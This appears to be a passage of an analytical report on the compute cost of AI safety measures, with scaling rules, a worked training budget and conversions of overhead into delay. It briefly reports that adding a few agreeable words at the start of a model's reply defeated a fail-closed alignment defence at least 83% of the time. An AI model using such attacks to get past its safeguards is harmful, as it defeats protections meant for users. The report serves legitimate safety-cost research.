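Howe and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when attackers and defenders both double their compute. If a developer had to quadruple its adversarial training compute to offset each doubling of attackers' compute, keeping attack success at 10% against attackers with ten times the compute would take a hundred times as much adversarial training. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), however, found that larger models take more compute to attack but are not correspondingly harder to break.

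An attacker can also switch to a method the developer didn't train against. Fail-closed alignment held average attack success to 0.5% on Llama 3 8B in the main tests, but the same model gave harmful answers at least 83% of the time when Coalson and Hong began its reply with a few agreeable words. Closing a gap like this takes another round of searching, training and testing, so the compute for one round is a lower bound on what a developer will need while the model is in use.

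## Projecting the overhead to larger models and adding up a budget

In the adversarial training data that Canale analysed, larger models needed more compute to become robust, but less relative to their pretraining compute. A measure can therefore use more compute in larger models while its relative overhead shrinks. To project that overhead, a developer has to know how fast both the measure's compute and the training budget grow.

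### The exponent rule

Suppose that a measure's compute grows as N^a and the training budget as N^b, where N is the number of parameters. The measure's share of the budget then changes as

N^(a − b)

The share falls if a is below b, stays constant if they are equal, and grows if a is above b.

The value of b depends on how the amount of training text changes with model size. In Canale's analysis, every model had trained on the same amount of text, so b was 1. If a developer increases the text in proportion to model size, b is 2. For adversarial training, where a was about 0.60, a model ten times larger would need a share of the budget 2.5 times smaller at b = 1 and 25 times smaller at b = 2. A measure with an a of 1.2 would take up a growing share at b = 1 and a shrinking share at b = 2.

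Some studies count failures or training examples instead of compute. Canale points out that one then has to add the exponent for the compute per correction to the exponent for the count. If the number of failures grows as N^0.5 and correcting each one takes compute proportional to N, a is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

### Which costs grow with the model

Some overhead doesn't depend on the model's size, so a is 0. Examples are the compute used to make a list of dangerous terms, label data for training a classifier, and build a library of concepts. This kind of overhead made up about 70% of the compute for O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

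Other costs grow, but more slowly than the model. If a developer increases a transformer's width and depth together and keeps the number of concepts fixed, the compute per token of Steerling-8B's concept module grows only as about the cube root of the model's parameter count. Madsen and colleagues project that the module would make up less than 1% of the parameters in frontier models.

A reference model or reward model as large as the model being trained adds the same percentage to reinforcement learning (RL) compute at every model size. Its share of total training compute still rises if RL takes up more of that total.

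Model size does not reliably predict overhead that depends on task length. Rollout labels, for example, take 9 times the compute of an ordinary attempt on a ten-step task and 99 times on a hundred-step task. Overhead also grows with the gap between the model and its overseer, because an overseer who understands less of the model's work has to judge it in smaller pieces. Shortening the steps from 1,000 tokens to 100, with a judge that still writes 500 tokens about each, raises the extra RL compute from about 38% to 150%.

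The essay *Safety tax functions* makes a similar point about safety in general. People sometimes talk about solving alignment once, or about spending a constant fraction of resources on it forever. Both are special cases of a safety tax that can vary with a technology's capability.

### The measures compared

The table gives each measure's compute in the tests or worked examples from earlier sections, and how its share should change with model size.

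| Measure | Overhead or compute used | Largest model tested | Share as models grow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | 0.8%, plus any effect of lost text | 6.9 billion parameters | Falls, since the classifier can stay small | Argued |
| Adding text that shows good conduct | About 2.5%, plus any lost capability | 6.9 billion | Constant if the text stays at 1% of the corpus, otherwise falls | Argued |
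| Removable part built in from the start (SGTM) | About 5% on general knowledge | 254 million | Unknown | None |
| Removable experts added later (REX) | About 0.01%, plus lost capability | 35 billion, 3 billion active | Falls if the same amount of text is enough | Argued |
| Unlearning and distillation | 80–107% at the strongest setting | 300 million | Constant if the same share of pretraining is enough | Argued |
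| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Unknown | None |
| Concept module | About 6%, plus any lost efficiency | 8 billion | Falls if the list of concepts stays fixed | Argued, with some support from sweeps |
| Parity bottleneck layers | 8 to 14 times the training time | 1.3 billion | Unknown | None |
| Autoencoders for a finished model | 1.6% for a million features per layer | GPT-4, one layer | Falls unless the number of features grows quickly | Argued |
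| Step rewards, reward model of equal size | 25% of RL compute for scoring, plus labels | 70 billion | Constant, but label costs rise with task length | Argued |
| Short horizons with a model judge | About 38% of RL compute, plus lost efficiency | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rises with task length or a weaker overseer | Argued |
| Reward for informative reasoning | From a few percent to 375% of RL compute | 120 billion | Depends on the length of answers | Argued |
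| Adversarial training | 0.03–0.3% of pretraining compute | 2.6 billion | Falls | Measured |
| Correcting false or risky answers | Under 0.00001% of pretraining tokens | 72 billion | Falls over the whole range | Measured |

Only the last two rows have a measured exponent, and both of those safety measures took well under 1% of pretraining compute. For the measures that take the most compute, whether the overhead grows or shrinks with scale is either unknown or inferred from counting operations. Such a count is reliable for the operations but leaves out lost capability, which could grow or shrink with scale independently.

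### Why fits on small models can be too optimistic

A developer who fits a single power law to the total compute that several safety measures use on small models will usually underestimate the total for large ones. Canale proves this for any sum of power laws with positive terms and different exponents.

The total's local exponent, its slope on a logarithmic graph, is the average of the measures' exponents, weighted by each measure's current share of the total. As models grow, the faster-growing measures take up more of the total, so this average moves towards the largest exponent. It rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which can't be negative. The curve therefore bends upwards, and a straight line fitted to small models underestimates the total at every larger size.

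For example, suppose one measure uses 0.9 units of compute at the smallest size and grows with an exponent of 0.4, while another uses 0.1 units and grows with an exponent of 1.2. The last column shows the projection from the two smallest sizes:

| Model size | Slow measure | Fast measure | Total | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 25 | 31 | 15 |
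| 10,000 | 36 | 6,310 | 6,345 | 219 |

The projection is half the true total overhead at 100 times the starting size and 1/29 of it at 10,000 times. If the training budget grows in proportion to model size, the overhead's share of the budget falls by 70% by the time models are about 60 times larger than the smallest, then starts to rise. So a falling share in small models doesn't guarantee that the share will keep falling in larger ones.

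The error is larger if the developer also misses some failures and the missed failures grow at least as fast as the ones it finds. Canale illustrates this with a toy model with invented numbers. A fit to the detected failures in small models gives an exponent of 0.91, which suggests that safety work grows roughly in proportion to model size. The exponent for all failures eventually reaches 1.30. Of the 0.39 difference, 0.24 comes from the bend in the curve and 0.15 from the undetected failures.

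The proof doesn't apply if a measure's overhead levels off or disappears in large models, where a fit to small models can overestimate it. The proof also requires each exponent to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a change of training method between sizes. It also doesn't cover negative terms, such as a measure that improves capability, or measures whose work overlaps, such as the corrections for truthfulness and risky dispositions.

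The measured corrections show some sign of bending upward as models grow. For stated dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up. At 72 billion parameters, curved fits gave an exponent of 0.99 for stated dispositions (interval 0.63 to 1.33) and 1.15 for truthfulness (interval 0.04 to 2.34). These analyses were exploratory, and noisy runs can produce a similar bend. One unusual sycophancy run at 72 billion parameters did so.

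Going from 72 billion to a trillion parameters would multiply the compute for correcting dispositions by 3.5 with an exponent of 0.48 and by about 14 with an exponent of 0.99. Either way, these corrections would remain a negligible part of training compute. An error in the exponent matters much more for a measure that already takes several percent of the budget.

### A budget for one training run

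Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If RL makes up 8% of total training compute, as the reasoning stages did for Olmo 3, it adds 5.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, for a baseline of 6.5 × 10²⁴.

The developer filters the pretraining data with two 224-million-parameter classifiers. It adds text showing good conduct, equal to 1% of the corpus and written by a model the same size as the one being trained. After pretraining, it trains a million-feature autoencoder for each of 80 layers. It sets aside 0.03% of pretraining compute for adversarial training and corrections, the share that the largest model in Canale's analysis needed. During RL, a judge the same size as the trained model writes 500 tokens about each 1,000-token step. Software calculates the reward for informative reasoning, and outputs make up a tenth of each attempt.

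| Measure | Extra FLOPs | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 9 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| Good-conduct text | 8 × 10²² | 1.2% |
| Autoencoders | 9.8 × 10²² | 1.5% |
| Adversarial training and corrections | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.03% |
| Judge for each step | 2.0 × 10²³ | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 2.0 × 10²³ | 3.0% |
| Total | 5.8 × 10²³ | 8.9% |

The two RL measures use about two thirds of the extra compute, although RL is only 8% of the baseline. The estimate for the judge depends heavily on whether the software reprocesses the whole history at every step. If it did so in a hundred-step task, the judge would use about 13 times as much compute as the rest of RL, and the total would rise from 1.09 to about 2.1 times the baseline.

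This budget leaves out step rewards from a process reward model because the judge already scores each step. Similarly, a developer would normally use either a data filter or a removable part to handle the same dangerous knowledge. Adding up every row of the comparison table would therefore count some work more than once.

### Which overheads add and which multiply

Overheads calculated separately can be added together once each is expressed as a share of the whole run's compute. The judge and the reasoning reward each come to 38% of RL compute. Summed before rounding, they make 75% of RL compute, but only 6% of the whole run's compute.

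Overheads multiply when one measure increases the amount of work that another has to process. Suppose the developer also drops a length penalty, so that attempts become 43% longer. The judge and the reasoning reward then have more text to process, and RL takes 1.43 × 1.75, or 2.5, times its baseline compute. Adding the percentages would give 2.18, an underestimate equal to 2.6% of the whole run's baseline compute when RL makes up 8% of the run and 27% when RL makes up 85%.

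Lost capability multiplies the whole budget, because the developer has to train for longer to recover it and use the safety measures on the additional training too. If s is RL's share of the baseline, p is the extra compute for the other stages as a share of those stages, and r is the extra compute for RL as a share of RL, the total is

[1 + (1 − s)p + sr] / q

times the baseline. Here q is the finished model's equivalent compute as a share of the baseline's. In the example, p is 3.1% and r is 75%. If the model performs like a baseline trained with 5% less compute, q is 0.95 and the overhead rises from 8.9% to 14.6%.

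The 5% is an assumption and the least certain number in the budget, because the losses from filtering and short-horizon training are poorly known. If the loss were 20%, the overhead of the same measures would be 36%. An architecture that takes eight times the compute, such as the larger ParityTransformer, would multiply the entire budget by eight.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning

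Published shares for RL and other post-training vary by more than a factor of a hundred, partly because developers count different stages.

| Model | Stages counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | All post-training | 0.2% of GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Stages specific to the reasoning model | 8% of GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | All post-training | Over 9% of cost |
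| EngGPT2 (March 2026) | All post-training | 1.6% of GPU-hours, 0.6% of FLOPs |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Additional training and RL | 85% of compute |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million GPU-hours of training as post-training. This understates the compute behind the model's reasoning ability, because DeepSeek distilled some of that ability from its R1 models. A year later, according to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's post-training compute was more than 10% of its pretraining compute, or at least 9% of the two combined.

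Cursor's *Composer* page confirms the 85% figure for Composer 2.5. That figure covers all of the company's additional training, so it is an upper limit on RL's share. Other recent models remain close to the older pattern. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the released RL run took 763 of about 53,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4%. The total excludes pretraining the base model. Fine-tuning on examples took over 17,000 GPU-hours.

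The overhead also depends on whether compute is measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training's share is 2.5 times larger in GPU-hours than in FLOPs, because generating text, frequent synchronisation and small batches use processors inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates that pretraining uses 15–35% of a processor's peak speed. For RL, they give 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. If RL runs at a third of the efficiency of pretraining, an RL stage with 10% of the total FLOPs takes 25% of the total processor time.

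Here is the overhead of the example budget at different RL shares, with the other assumptions unchanged:

| RL's share of the baseline | Extra operations | Overhead including a 5% capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| 8% | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 39% | 46% |
| 85% | 64% | 73% |

The safety measures are the same in every row. A developer that moves compute from pretraining to RL therefore has to update its estimate even if its safety practices haven't changed.

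### Converting overhead into delay

Developers' training budgets grow quickly, so an overhead can also be expressed as the time until the budget has grown enough to cover it:

delay in years = ln(overhead factor) / ln(yearly growth in compute)

The overhead factor is 1 plus the overhead, so a 6% overhead gives a factor of 1.06. If compute grows 2.5-fold per year, a factor of 1.06 is equivalent to 23 days of growth, and a factor of 100 is equivalent to about five years.

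That growth rate describes the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold per year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, at 5-fold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6, Epoch AI reports. At the faster rate, the delays are 43% shorter:

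| Overhead | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 23 days | 13 days |
| 14.6%, example budget with 8% RL | 54 days | 31 days |
| 73%, example budget with 85% RL | 7 months | 4 months |
| 8 times the compute | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times the compute | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times the compute | 7.5 years | 4.3 years |

The 5-fold rate is the better choice for a frontier developer whose budget still follows the historical trend. Epoch AI attributes that trend to more chips, longer training runs and better processors. Developers can't keep lengthening their runs or taking a larger share of the world's chips indefinitely, so growth may slow towards the 2.5-fold rate. The same overhead would then cause a longer delay.

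Better algorithms shorten the delay, because the developer with the safety measure benefits from them too. If they reduced the compute needed tenfold per year, the rough estimate mentioned earlier, while compute itself grew 5-fold, effective compute would grow 50-fold per year and a factor of 100 would correspond to a delay of 14 months.

A developer can accommodate a small overhead by running the same processors for longer, without waiting for a larger budget. An overhead of 6% adds about 5 days to a 90-day run. This is impractical for a measure that multiplies training compute by 100, because the run would take almost 25 years. Neither calculation includes the time people need to design a measure, debug it and test the result.

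### What developers disclose

Developers often report compute by training stage, which gives an upper limit on some safety costs. Fine-tuning and alignment together took about 4,000 of EngGPT2's 250,000 GPU-hours. At the report's price of €2 per GPU-hour, alignment cost at most about €8,000 of roughly €500,000. This limit covers only the training. The GPU-hours reported for the Indic model, for example, exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and experiments.

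Other developers combine safety training with training for other goals. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about 35 billion active parameters trained on about 34 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the usual rule. The company then used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into a single model. The third specialist's training teaches it when to comply as well as when to refuse, so counting all of that compute as safety overhead would be an overestimate.

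The same report shows that a large developer can already measure a safety overhead. Microsoft AI tests each proposed change on a series of models of increasing size and divides the equivalent compute by the compute used. It requires evidence at several sizes because the benefits of a change often shrink as compute grows. One rejected design had a ratio of 0.94 when the company counted FLOPs and 0.73 when it counted time, which correspond to overheads of 6% and 37%. The design had nothing to do with safety, but a safety measure that uses processors inefficiently could also have a small overhead in FLOPs and a much larger one in time.

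The company usually runs its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter and its main training runs at 500 to 1,000. Some measures, such as training autoencoders on a fixed amount of text, don't use more compute when pretraining gets longer, so their share of the budget in the main run would be roughly a fifth of their share in the tests. A filter that reads every training token would keep the same share.

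### Reserving expensive measures for risky tasks

A developer might accept a very large overhead if it applied only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that much of the benefit of AI safety may come from using expensive, specialised agents for fewer than 1% of tasks. If an agent that costs 100 times as much handles 0.1% of actions, the total cost rises by about 10%, a difference that competitors would find hard to exploit.

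The developer first has to identify the risky actions. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests learning which tasks are critical, such as changes to an important database, and designing work so that few agents can perform them, much as companies let only a few employees access the bank account. A high price would also help identify these tasks, since customers would pay it mainly for important work. A commenter objected that "top n% of tasks" is ambiguous, because tasks could be ranked by risk or by the model's capability. The commenter added that developers already run classifiers on every prompt.

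The saving depends on how precisely the developer can pick out dangerous actions. If it has to send 1% of actions to the expensive agent to catch the 0.1% that are dangerous, the total cost roughly doubles.

Gooen's arithmetic mostly concerns the cost of using a model. Training compute doesn't depend on usage, so a specialised agent that took 100 times the baseline's compute to train would still take 100 times as much if it handled only 0.1% of actions. To reduce that compute, the developer would have to make the agent smaller or less capable. Training a weight-sparse model at the level of GPT-3, for example, would add between 6% and 60% to the compute for a run the size of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

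The idea applies better to training signals, which Gooen also mentions. A developer could use a compute-heavy overseer for a small part of RL and an ordinary judge for the rest. In the example budget, an overseer that used 100 times as much compute per step as the ordinary judge, but judged only one step in a thousand, would add about 4% to RL compute.
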